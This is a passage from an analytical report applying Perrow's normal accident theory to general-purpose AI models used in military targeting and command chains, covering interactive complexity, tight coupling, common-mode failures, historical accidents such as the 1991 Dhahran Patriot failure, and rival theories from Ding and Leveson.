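# Tight coupling and interactive complexity when general-purpose AI models are wired into weapons and command systems

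## Military decision chains and what a general-purpose model changes in them

Military targeting means choosing what to attack and with what. Software has done parts of it for decades. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites Patriot and Aegis, two air defense systems the United States fielded in the 1980s that could fire on incoming aircraft and missiles automatically once an operator switched on that mode. Each such program had a fixed job. In the 2020s militaries began adding general-purpose AI models, mostly language models of the kind behind chatbots, which can summarize reports, search databases, draft plans and operate other programs.

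General-purpose models make mistakes of their own, but the harder problem is that they connect systems that used to be separate. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee and cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled when one step follows another quickly and in a fixed way, with little spare time and few spare people or alternative routes for recovering from an error. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with both properties will sooner or later have accidents that no single broken part explains.

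### From sensor to strike

A decision chain, which soldiers often call the kill chain, is the series of steps from sensing something to acting on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the American version in detail as a cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the damage.

Suppose a drone films trucks coming and going at a warehouse. Intelligence analysts study the footage and try to work out what the building is, what it does for the enemy and how much its loss would matter. If it looks like a possible target, they open an electronic folder that will hold the intelligence, aimpoints and legal notes. Once the folder meets a set standard, the building goes onto a list of candidate targets.

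National intelligence agencies may then vet the candidate target to check that the analysts have understood what it is. Vetting is optional, and its result does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky cases. Separately, a board or similar body validates the target by confirming that it fits the commander's guidance and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places.

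Next, one part of the joint force, such as its air component, nominates the warehouse. A nomination is a proposal to attack a particular object. Specialists match a weapon to the building and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The commander, or a delegate, approves, amends or rejects the ranked list of targets, and cases with enough expected civilian harm go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Planners assign aircraft and issue orders, crews plan the flight, and someone must confirm the identification again before a weapon is released. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* makes it a principle to combine planners, operators, intelligence staff and military lawyers, who each know something the others do not.

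The planned decision chain for aircraft takes 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide it into overlapping stages, including 24 hours to develop and nominate targets, 30 to choose weapons and allocate aircraft, and 6 to write the orders. Commanders find the delay very frustrating, and when they need to strike a target sooner, they use a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike in Baghdad in April 2003. Someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m., a bomber was on its way by 2:48, and it had bombed the site by 3 p.m. Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him eight months later.

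The same standards apply in principle to the fast sequence, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that staff may know the target in less detail. They also acknowledge that an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons can run most of the sequence by itself, with a much shorter approval process.

The 72 hours partly serve as a safety margin, though nobody designed them as one, because they give many people a chance to notice a mistake. That chance may be smaller than the number of checks suggests, since the board, the weapons specialist and the lawyer may all be working from the same folder, or from a targeting officer's summary of it. If the folder is wrong about what the warehouse is, their agreement adds little assurance.

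### Two kinds of software

Engineers write or train purpose-built software for one specified function, such as tracking aircraft. This software may well be a neural network, so it can also be AI. A general-purpose model is an AI model, usually a language model, that developers train broadly and users apply to many tasks it wasn't specifically built for. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) explain that the model learns which words tend to follow which from very large amounts of text, and that developers can afterwards adapt it to a new use with relatively little data. Its output is a statistical prediction, and the same question can produce different answers.

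Weapon-target assignment shows the contrast well because both kinds of software have done it. A defender decides which interceptor to send at which incoming missile. Suppose there are two missiles, one heading for something worth 10 units and one for something worth 4, and two interceptors that each hit 70 percent of the time, independently of each other. Sending one at each missile leaves an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2 units. Sending both at the more dangerous missile leaves 0.09 × 10 + 4 = 4.9, and sending both at the other leaves 10.36, so the right answer is to split them. This calculation fully specifies the task. The inputs are numbers within known ranges, the output is a pairing, and a tester can run any number of small cases and mark every answer right or wrong.

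In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) used a language model to assign interceptors to threats by reasoning about the positions and movements of the interceptors, threats and defended sites. They argue that conventional algorithms cope badly when the situation is uncertain and changing, and they report more consistent and adaptable assignments in simulation. They may be right, but the model is attractive because it can weigh priorities nobody has written into a formula, and without a formula testers have no correct answer to compare its assignments against.

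A conventional assignment program will usually reject an entry in the wrong format, but a language model accepts any text, including text that is garbled, out of date or planted by the enemy, and returns a fluent paragraph. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) write in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that language models can confidently state falsehoods and invent reasons for a recommendation, which makes people more likely to accept a bad one.

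Probasco and colleagues worry mainly about scope. A tool that works out which ground a sniper can see from a given spot has a clearly defined task, so testers can check how well it does that task. Some early demonstrations of military language models showed what Probasco and colleagues call a "battle buddy", which identified enemy units, looked up facts about countries, drafted plans and sent commands to a vehicle. Operators will try such a model on tasks that nobody tested. Assaad and Williams argue that a machine's unpredictability cannot exceed its purpose and capabilities. That limit offers some reassurance about a radar tracker, but it is very loose for a model whose purpose is to help with whatever the user types.

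Purpose-built software is not safe by default either. Probasco and colleagues also cite research finding that few tactical or operational models, other than physics-based ones, have ever been adequately validated, and commanders get them anyway. Conversely, a language model that may only fill in one form, with fields that a second program checks, is much easier to test than a battle buddy. Safety therefore depends a good deal on how narrowly the integrator confines the model.

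### Where a model can enter the chain

"The military uses AI for targeting" could describe many different kinds of systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues for dropping the umbrella term and separates, among other things, systems that process intelligence, systems that recommend targets and systems inside weapons. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that many of the military jobs people propose for language models are jobs for machine learning in general. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, lists AI-assisted targeting tasks ranging from fusing data to assessing damage after a strike, and many of these tasks don't need a language model.

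Summarizing is probably the most natural first use for a general-purpose model in a military decision chain, since staff already condense folders into briefs and a model does it faster. Omissions in its summaries are hard to notice, because a summary without the one report of children in a building reads as smoothly as a complete one.

A model can also introduce errors that are hard to notice when it is just querying a database. An officer might ask in plain English for all air defense sites that intelligence has confirmed in the past month, which the model turns into a formal query. If the query filters on the date someone last edited the record, when the officer meant the date of the last sighting, the list may contain the wrong sites but will still look reasonable.

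A model can also propose targets, for example by combining scattered reports to identify a building as a possible headquarters. These proposals go straight into the review queue, so more proposals take up more of every downstream reviewer's time.

When the model drafts plans, it produces courses of action, the military term for alternative ways of carrying out a mission. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) notes that language models show promise at producing these quickly, but that little research exists on fitting AI into the planning procedures set by doctrine. A commander who chooses only among the model's drafts does not see the options it left out.

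The largest change comes when the model can call other software, because its output can then take effect before anyone has read it. Such connections already exist. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting platform, can pass target data and fire orders to the artillery's own control system once a human approves.

Many officers think AI's role should stop at that human approval. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (2026), retired general David Deptula, who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, says the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain and AI that controls it. That distinction may be critical for legal responsibility, but it matters less for accidents, because a person can approve every strike while relying on a summary, a query and a proposal that all came from one model.

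### A broken part and a system accident

Suppose a radar's transmitter burns out. The screen goes dark, the crew notices, and a neighboring unit covers the gap. This is a component failure, and the remedy is a better transmitter or a spare.

Suppose a supply convoy changes roads, and the sergeant in charge reports it in a rambling message. A language model summarizing the morning's messages includes the old road but omits the change. To reduce clutter, the mapping software hides any friendly vehicle that has not reported its position for thirty minutes, and the convoy has disappeared from the map because a hill is blocking its radio. A drone then shows trucks on the new road, which the enemy used yesterday. The analyst sees no friendly vehicles there on the map, reads in the summary that the convoy is on the old road, and nominates the trucks as a target. The aircraft overhead has ten minutes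 of fuel left when the reviewer asks the same model whether any friendly units are nearby, and the model answers from the same summary.

Each fault in this invented case is small, and the staff had probably lived with all of them for months. This is a system accident, which Perrow called a "normal accident": several failures interact in a way nobody foresaw and cause harm that none of them would have caused alone.

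Purpose-built software might have prevented it, since a reporting form with a compulsory field for the route would have made the sergeant state the new road. But the sergeant might have skipped the form, and the rule that hid the convoy from the map was itself purpose-built software working as its designers intended. The model's particular contribution was to supply information to both the analyst and the reviewer, so that one omission looked like two sources in agreement.

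### An illustrative chain

The numbers in this example are invented to make designs easier to compare. A headquarters receives 1,000 target nominations a day. Two percent of them, or 20 a day, are wrong because, for example, the building is a clinic or the coordinates are for the house next door. Twenty reviewers are on duty at all times.

That comes to 480 hours of reviewing a day, or just under 29 minutes for each nomination if one person reviews each and nobody takes a break. Each desk receives 50 nominations in 24 hours, and on average one of them is wrong. But if half the day's nominations arrive within two hours, reviewers have less than five minutes for each of those, which the daily average doesn't show.

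The 2 percent could be twenty unrelated errors, any of which an alert reviewer might catch, or one outdated database entry that ended up in twenty folders. In the second case, reviewers who all consult that database, or who all query one model that draws on it, may approve all twenty. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables or misleads several parts that people assumed were independent.

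The volume resembles the opening day of the 2026 American campaign against Iran, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, according to General Dan Caine in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). But CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of over 13,000 by April 6, an average of about 340 a day. These figures also count strikes, not nominations, and planners had been working on that set of targets for months or years. Twenty happens to be the size of the Army team that, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recount, used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had occupied 2,000 people in 2003. The 2 percent figure is not based on any measurement.

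### Two questions, and the trouble with counting

Do general-purpose models make system accidents more likely than purpose-built software would in the same place? Which designs leave time and room to catch an error before a weapon lands? The first question compares the models with purpose-built software because decision chains without language models also fail. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

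Counting accidents under each kind of software is mostly a poor way to compare them. Suppose the invented chain runs for thirty days and handles 30,000 nominations without a system accident. If the true rate were one in 10,000, or one accident every ten days on average, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of a month without any. This calculation also assumes that accidents happen independently and that somebody notices them, and neither assumption is safe here.

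Other kinds of evidence have to fill the gap, and each has a weakness. Perrow's theory identifies dangerous arrangements but doesn't estimate how often they cause accidents. Accident investigators can trace an interaction minute by minute, but they start from disasters and never see the similar chains that did not fail. Researchers who study organizations with good safety records have mostly watched crews who had years to learn their equipment, which is rarely possible when the software changes every few months. Experimenters can measure how often people overrule a bad recommendation, but seldom with lives at stake or in the tenth hour of a shift. Tests of a model don't cover the headquarters that uses it. Engineers can show only that a safeguard contains the faults they thought of. Observing the real systems would provide the best evidence, but secrecy makes this difficult. Even after the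 strikes on Iran, RUSI could not establish how closely humans had supervised the AI-enabled steps.

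## Theory: why complex, tightly coupled systems have accidents

Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He set out the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999). Four things went wrong at the plant. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. Perrow writes in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), that the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, the four problems produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what the others had missed.

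By "normal" Perrow did not mean frequent. Dying is normal too, Perrow remarks, and each of us does it only once.

### Complex and linear interactions

An interaction is linear when it belongs to a familiar sequence, as on an assembly line, or when people can see what is about to happen. A crane operator whose load is about to fall on a boiler knows what will happen next. All other interactions are complex. Perrow counts the production of F-16 fighters as linear and a university as complex, so the term has little to do with how advanced the technology is. Most interactions are linear even in complex systems, so linear and complex systems differ in degree.

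One of Perrow's examples is an oil tanker, the Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it, and then leaked around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire crew opened a door and set off a series of explosions. Three nearly empty gas tanks stored behind the door had burst in the heat, but the fire crew believed that oil vapor filled the space and retreated.

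The cargo and the engine were connected by being next to each other, not by design, and proximity is the first of Perrow's eight signs of complexity. The second is common-mode connections, in which several parts depend on one. Subsystems may also be interconnected, so that trouble spreads between them, and substitutes for materials or staff may be scarce. Feedback loops return a part's output to it as input, and unfamiliar loops surprise operators. Controls may interact, so that adjusting one changes what another does. Information may be indirect. At Three Mile Island, the control room showed what command a valve had received, but not whether the valve had responded. Finally, people may have only a limited understanding of the process.

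### Tight and loose coupling

Perrow's signs of tight coupling include time pressure, a fixed order of steps, and a lack of spare resources and alternative routes. A tightly coupled system is also mostly limited to the buffers and substitutes its designers planned in advance. People in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them. A university, for example, can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision next term.

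Luck can help even in tightly coupled systems. At Three Mile Island, the operators kept the coolant moving with two pumps not designed to cool a reactor core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

Perrow combined the two properties in a grid:

| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
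| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms, mining, "military adventures" |

System accidents belong mainly in the top right cell of Perrow's chart, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam can fail catastrophically, but engineers can usually trace the failure to a component that gave way. Perrow put military early warning at the top of the chart, with the tightly coupled systems, and military adventures at the bottom, with the loosely coupled ones. Campaigns are full of surprises, but commanders have usually been able to pause, reroute or try something else. The 72-hour targeting cycle has some of that looseness, and the fast sequence for urgent targets has much less.

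A system's place on the grid can change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled when rules on separation and narrow routes kept aircraft further apart.

### Who should be in charge?

Tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move too fast for debate and only people at the top can see the whole system. Complex systems need local discretion, because the people closest to the work can best recognize an odd combination of small failures. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both arrangements. Perrow found no clear way to provide them without a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient, though researchers who study high-reliability organizations are more optimistic.

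Targeting requires both local discretion and central control, and the two conflict. An analyst who notices a playground behind a supposed headquarters needs the authority to stop the process, while a commander coordinating forty aircraft needs everyone to keep to the schedule. Perrow observed that designers and managers tend to favor centralization, and that risky systems usually err on that side. A general-purpose model could strengthen this tendency by giving senior officers a summary of everything, which they may mistake for complete knowledge. It could also help the analyst see the wider picture without asking headquarters. Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA* similarly argues that AI is most dangerous in centralized, tightly coupled organizations, but can also help them decentralize.

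### When safety devices cause accidents

Engineers usually respond to possible failures by adding backups, alarms and automatic shutoffs. These often work, but each is also a new part that can fail and may connect things that used to be separate. One of the American Ranger probes reached the moon with no power left because a testing circuit, itself a safety device, had shorted. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown, as Perrow notes in the updated edition of *Normal Accidents*.

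A false alarm in June 1980 shows the mechanism. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, used a device called a multiplexer to send warnings to other command posts. To confirm that the lines were open, the multiplexer continuously sent a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A 46-cent chip failed and changed zeros to twos, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's staff could not see the error in the outgoing messages because they had no monitor showing what their equipment was sending. But they knew that neither the satellites nor the radars had detected a launch, and they rejected the alarm. When it recurred three days later, they rejected it again in less than three minutes.

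A safety check caused the alarm, and other safety checks showed it was false. The satellites and radars helped because they did not depend on the multiplexer. E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety* whom Perrow cites, concluded that common-mode failures come from adding complexity to designs, often to prevent such failures.

A hypothetical example shows why independence matters. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of wrong target nominations, independently of the others. Two reviewers will both miss 1 percent, and three will all miss 0.1 percent. But suppose they all read the same model-written summary, and in 5 percent of the wrong nominations it hides the error completely. Two reviewers will then both miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6 percent. Adding a third reduces this only to about 5.1 percent, so the headquarters gains little from the extra check.

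Extra checks can also change how people behave. Each reviewer may leave the hard work to the next, or a commander who sees three checks may decide the process can safely run faster. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work on nuclear weapons accidents extended Perrow's theory, argued that redundancy may do more harm than good. That seems too strong as a general rule, given what the satellites did in 1980. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), Perrow advises designing safety measures in from the start, because later additions cause a disproportionate share of accidents. Perrow also recommends dividing systems into units joined by links that people monitor, even though this is less efficient.

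### An aircraft tracker and a language model

Suppose an air defense crew uses an aircraft tracker, which joins radar returns that seem to come from the same object and estimates where the object is heading. Suppose also that a targeting headquarters uses a language model to summarize reports, query databases, draft target folders and answer reviewers' questions. The ratings below are judgments, not measurements. A "high" rating means that the component pushes the surrounding system toward complexity.

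| Sign of complexity | Aircraft tracker | Language model for targeting support |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Low: handles one kind of data | High: unrelated documents sit side by side in its input |
| Common-mode connections | Medium: several displays may use one track | High: analyst, planner and reviewer may all rely on it |
| Interconnected subsystems | Medium: fixed links to radar and weapons | High: links to many databases and programs |
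| Limited substitutions | High: a crew can't plot dozens of fast aircraft by hand | Low: analysts can read the reports themselves |
| Feedback loops | Medium: past estimates shape new ones, in a way engineers know | Medium: staff may file its summaries, which it later reads as sources |
| Interacting controls | Low: a limited set of documented settings | High: instructions, wording and retrieved documents all affect the answer |
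| Indirect information | High: the crew sees a symbol, not an aircraft | High: staff see prose about reports about a building |
| Limited understanding | Medium: engineers can analyze most of the method | High: nobody can trace fully why it chose a sentence |

The model rates as more complex on five of the eight criteria. The criteria overlap and some matter more than others, so this result should not be read as a five-to-one score. Common-mode connections probably matter most here, for the reason the reviewer calculation shows.

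The proximity row is perhaps the least obvious. A language model receives its instructions, the reports and the user's question as one stretch of text, so a remark in one report can affect how it describes a building in another. The oil in the tanker had to travel through the ship, but nothing separates the two reports in the model unless an engineer processes them separately.

These ratings apply to broad use of the model. If an integrator limits the model to copying grid references from one type of report into a form, most of the high ratings fall. Some trackers would also get worse ratings than this one, especially those that merge data from many ships and aircraft.

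### What the headquarters chooses

The table below shows how coupling differs when a headquarters uses the same model in two ways. In the middle column, the headquarters treats the model's output as a draft. In the last column, it has set deadlines and connected the output directly to the next program.

| Coupling criterion | Aircraft tracker | Model as a drafting aid | Model with automatic hand-offs |
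|---|---|---|---|
| Can the work wait? | No, tracks go stale in seconds | Yes, often for hours | Barely, the next step starts at once |
| Can the order change? | Little | Yes, staff can check sources first | Little, software fixes the order |
| Are there other methods? | Some, such as another radar | Yes, manual analysis | Few, once staff stop practicing them |
| Are there spare people and equipment? | Few | Yes, if the analysts stay | Few, if the headquarters cuts posts |
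| Where do buffers come from? | Designers | Designers and alert colleagues | Mostly designers |
| Where do substitutes come from? | Designers | Improvisation, such as a phone call | Mostly designers |

The tracker is much more tightly coupled than the drafting aid, mainly because aircraft move fast. An airliner flying at 250 meters a second covers 15 kilometers in a minute, so a minute-old track is nearly useless. A warehouse doesn't move, so if the folder on it goes from draft to strike in ten minutes, it is usually because someone chose that pace, although trucks parked outside may be a good reason to hurry.

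So the model mostly changes the complexity of the decision chain, while the organization mostly chooses how tightly the chain is coupled. But the organization also affects complexity when it decides which databases the model can access. And because the model makes it easy to work faster, a headquarters may lose slack without ever deciding to remove it. Commanders see folders arriving in minutes and start planning around that speed, and analysts move to other jobs. A year later, the staff can no longer realistically go back to reading the reports by hand, and the coupling has tightened without anyone approving the change.

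Perrow's account of the Torrey Canyon shows how ordinary such choices are. In 1967 the tanker's experienced captain took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands, off southwest England, to save about six hours, because missing high tide at the destination would have meant waiting five days. Fishing boats delayed a turn, and when the captain then ordered a hard turn at full speed, the wheel did nothing because it was still set to automatic. The ship struck rocks and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. By taking the shortcut, the captain had given up time and sea room that might have let the crew recover from the mistakes, even though the ship's technology had not changed that day.

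### How a model might make a system simpler

New technology sometimes reduces complexity. Perrow's example is the jet engine, which is simpler in this sense than the piston engine. A language model might help in a similar way if it explained in plain words how the parts of a confusing system interact. For example, an operator could ask why a friendly unit had disappeared from the map and learn that the software hides any unit that has been silent for thirty minutes.

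There is some evidence that explanations help. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an experiment by Das and colleagues in which a program translated a simulated household robot's failures into ordinary language with about 90 percent accuracy. Inexperienced users became better at correcting the failures, particularly when the explanation included a reason (for example, the arm could not reach an object because the object was too far away).

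A wrong explanation can be worse than none. Williams and Yampolskiy point to two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island whose conflicting readings added to the confusion. They argue that an AI component that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading account of why. A household robot's mistakes were confined to closely related categories, while a language model can give an explanation unrelated to the real cause. Having the model quote the rule and the map's log would be safer, because the operator could check both.

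Noticing inconsistencies may be the more promising use. In the invented convoy case, a model that compared the sergeant's message with the map could have pointed out that the map didn't show a friendly unit on the new road. It would have needed the original message, because the summary had left out the change of route. The model would also raise false alarms, and if there were too many, staff would stop reading them. Using the model to settle questions is riskier than using it to raise them, because a false reassurance can remove an analyst's last reason to check, while a false alarm only wastes time.

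### How scholars have applied the theory to AI

Paul Scharre in 2016 and Stephanie Carvin in 2017 applied Perrow's ideas to autonomous weapons, and Matthijs Maas made a broader argument about AI in 2018. According to *Charles Perrow*, from the You On AI Field Guide, Maas found that AI systems have the same mixture of opacity and close connection that Perrow had found in older technologies, and that competition adds to the danger.

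Williams and Yampolskiy tried to turn the theory into a checklist. An assessor first lists everything an AI component can affect, since one output may control a valve, a flow of liquid and a chemical reaction. The assessor then rates the coupling and complexity of each item and uses the two ratings to determine the risk of system accidents. When interactions are complex, the risk is medium with low coupling, high with medium coupling and catastrophic with high coupling. Moderately complex interactions with high coupling produce a high risk. This scale would rate the language model as less risky than the aircraft tracker when used as a drafting aid, but as riskier than the tracker when hand-offs are automatic.

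That result seems roughly right for the chance of recovery, but the scale assumes that someone will use the time available. Williams and Yampolskiy ask about this separately. Their assessor records how long an output takes to have an effect, how much of the system's state people can observe, how often anyone looks at it, and how easily they can correct a fault. If correction would be difficult and the system can't go offline, they recommend keeping a backup that does not use AI.

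Their advice on central control is less convincing. For systems at medium risk or above, they recommend reducing complexity and adding centralized control around the AI component. But they write that centralization increases coupling even as it reduces complexity. A headquarters that followed the advice might make the model's behavior more uniform but have less room to recover when the model was wrong.

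Assaad and Williams apply ideas about complexity to the decision whether to go to war. They imagine a system in which one set of models monitors sensors for signs of escalation, another searches intelligence and news for unusual items, and a third uses the resulting threat analysis to suggest strategies. To their knowledge, no state uses such a system for this decision, except indirectly through intelligence work.

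They distinguish three categories of complexity. Interactive and nonlinear complexity comes from parts that depend on one another, so an error in one can have distant effects that are hard to trace. In their example, models that learned an enemy's habits in peacetime mislead a leader about where the enemy's forces will go in a crisis. Software complexity comes from models that learn and whose reasoning people can't readily inspect, which can lead users to trust them too much or too little. Dynamic complexity comes from speed and scale, including AI development that moves faster than safety rules.

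The most useful point in their third category is that sensors, analysts and news reports deliver information at different speeds, so a recommendation that seems to describe the present may mix information from several moments in the past. A targeting model could do the same with this morning's drone image and last week's report on who uses the building. Each might be accurate for its date, but the combined picture might never have been true.

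By Perrow's criteria, the three categories mostly describe complexity. The first covers connections, the second limited understanding, and the third a mix of old data and the pace of technical change. None isolates coupling, which matters because a military can add an hour to a process much more easily than it can make a neural network understandable. Assaad and Williams recommend that trained experts conduct a safety review, which can end in a decision not to use the system and which sets out the later changes that would require a new assessment. But their argument is conceptual, and they do not test whether any category makes accidents more frequent.

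### Can the theory be tested?

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, has been one of Perrow's most persistent critics. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Hopkins argued that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, has badly defined concepts, is wrong in some crucial respects and offers little help with policy. Hopkins added that attempts to expand the theory with ideas about power and group interests had instead replaced it. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), Hopkins questioned the case on which Perrow founded the theory, and in *Issues in safety science* (2014) Hopkins concluded that the theory fails to explain any real accident.

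Perrow concedes much of this in the encyclopedia article, which describes system accidents as rare and accidents caused by component failures as vastly more common. Perrow also does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as true system accidents, because each involved large, avoidable mistakes. Even at Three Mile Island, Perrow writes, the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. These concessions leave plenty of room for rival explanations, such as Nancy Leveson's emphasis on failures of control and Jeffrey Ding's on failures of procurement.

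A more serious charge is that nobody could refute the theory. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons to think so. A long record without an accident does not rule out one tomorrow, and an analyst can define the system so that an event either was or was not a normal accident. The convoy case shows how easy it is to redefine the system. An analyst who treats the summarizing software as the system will find that a component failed when it left out the change of route, while one who treats the whole headquarters as the system will find that several failures interacted.

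Their first reason applies mainly to the word "inevitable". If a system has an accident with probability *p* on any given day, the chance of at least one accident in *n* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This approaches certainty for any *p* above zero, so every imperfect system will have an accident if it runs long enough. The chance reaches one half after about 1,900 years if *p* is one in a million, but in less than two years if *p* is one in a thousand. A commander therefore needs to know whether complexity and tight coupling raise *p*, and by how much, because knowing only that an accident is inevitable is almost useless.

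*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) set out to recast the theory in engineering terms, after critics complained that its definitions were vague and that it gave no way to quantify complexity. Perrow cites work by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and supported the theory. Perrow is not a neutral judge of his own theory, and a result from refineries may not transfer to software that people use through conversation. Still, the work counters the claim that complexity and coupling can't be measured.

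A test of the theory has to measure a system's complexity and coupling before the outcome is known. Before January 1, 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would cause a worldwide chain of failures. Repairs prevented many of the problems, and the remaining failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. That may be correct, but if theorists lower their estimate of coupling whenever a disaster fails to happen, no outcome can count against the theory.

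Williams and Yampolskiy give a small example of how to do better. They estimated in advance that a robot vacuum cleaner could cause at most a few hundred dollars of damage. Before they had finished the paper, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to help. Because they had written the estimate down, everyone could see that it was wrong.

A military could test Perrow's theory in the same way by setting the boundaries of several headquarters and rating their complexity and coupling before installing a model, then recording near misses in which two or more failures combined. Near misses are more common than disasters, so the comparison would need fewer years of data. It would count against the theory if the complex, tightly coupled headquarters had no more of these near misses than the others, after adjusting for workload and diligence in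 reporting. Silvast and Kelman would keep teaching the theory in the meantime because, they argue, even if it is a truism, the people who build and run technological systems do not act as though they accept it.

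## Rival theories: accidents as failures of procurement or of control

Two other theories give different main causes for accidents, and a military that followed either one would spend its money differently. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, blames the way militaries buy software. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, blames inadequate control over how a system behaves and argues that engineers can find many of the dangers in advance.

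### Shutting operators out of design

Militaries have usually bought software in a fixed sequence that engineers call the waterfall model. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, testers try it, and the troops get it last. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that this makes accidents more likely because operators can't comment until changing the design has become slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions were made in the concept stage.

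Ding describes three ways this can lead to an accident. First, the interface may be confusing or easy to misuse. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who tested an early interface for the Patriot air defense system, told Ding that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded it anyway, having already paid for it. Second, developers may miss a hazard because they don't know how the troops will use the system. Third, operators may find the hazard so late that nobody fixes it.

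Perrow expects an accident to come from a combination of failures that nobody foresaw, while Ding expects that someone had already complained about the problem or would have if asked. Ding's main evidence is three accidents (the 1988 USS Vincennes shootdown, the 2003 Patriot friendly-fire incidents and the 2017 USS McCain collision) and one success. Ding introduces the theory with an earlier Patriot failure.

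### The clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not fire, because its computer was searching for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. The GAO, Congress's audit office, explained why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and used 24-bit arithmetic to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, much as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer lost just under a ten-millionth of a second at every tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the clock was off by about a third of a second. The Patriot used the time to predict where a Scud would appear next, and it ignored everything outside that area. The area shifted by 55 meters after 8 hours and by 137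 meters after 20 hours, which was enough to miss the missile. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, long enough for the area to shift by 687 meters.

Engineers had designed the Patriot for Europe, where crews would move it after a few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and ran for days. Restarting it would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock.

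The Army's Patriot office had known about the drift for two weeks. It received data on the problem from Israeli crews on February 11. American commanders had refused to attach recorders to their own systems, fearing that the recorders might shut them down. The office released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 it warned users about "very long run times" without specifying a length, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. It had been in Saudi Arabia since February 24, according to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991).

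Ding concludes that the Army did not prioritize the upgrade because its specialists misjudged how soldiers used the system, and that a better organizational culture could not have prevented the failure. GAO's account supports the point about misjudgment. But the programmers, who changed the software six times during the war, released their fix within five days, and Army officials blamed the remaining delay on wartime transport. The Israeli data showed a 20 percent shift after 8 hours, and the system lost its target at 50 percent, so simple multiplication would have given a limit of 20 hours, but nobody did it. A message telling crews to restart every eight hours would probably have been enough, and an organization better at passing on information could have sent one, regardless of how it bought its software.

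### Kessel Run in Kabul

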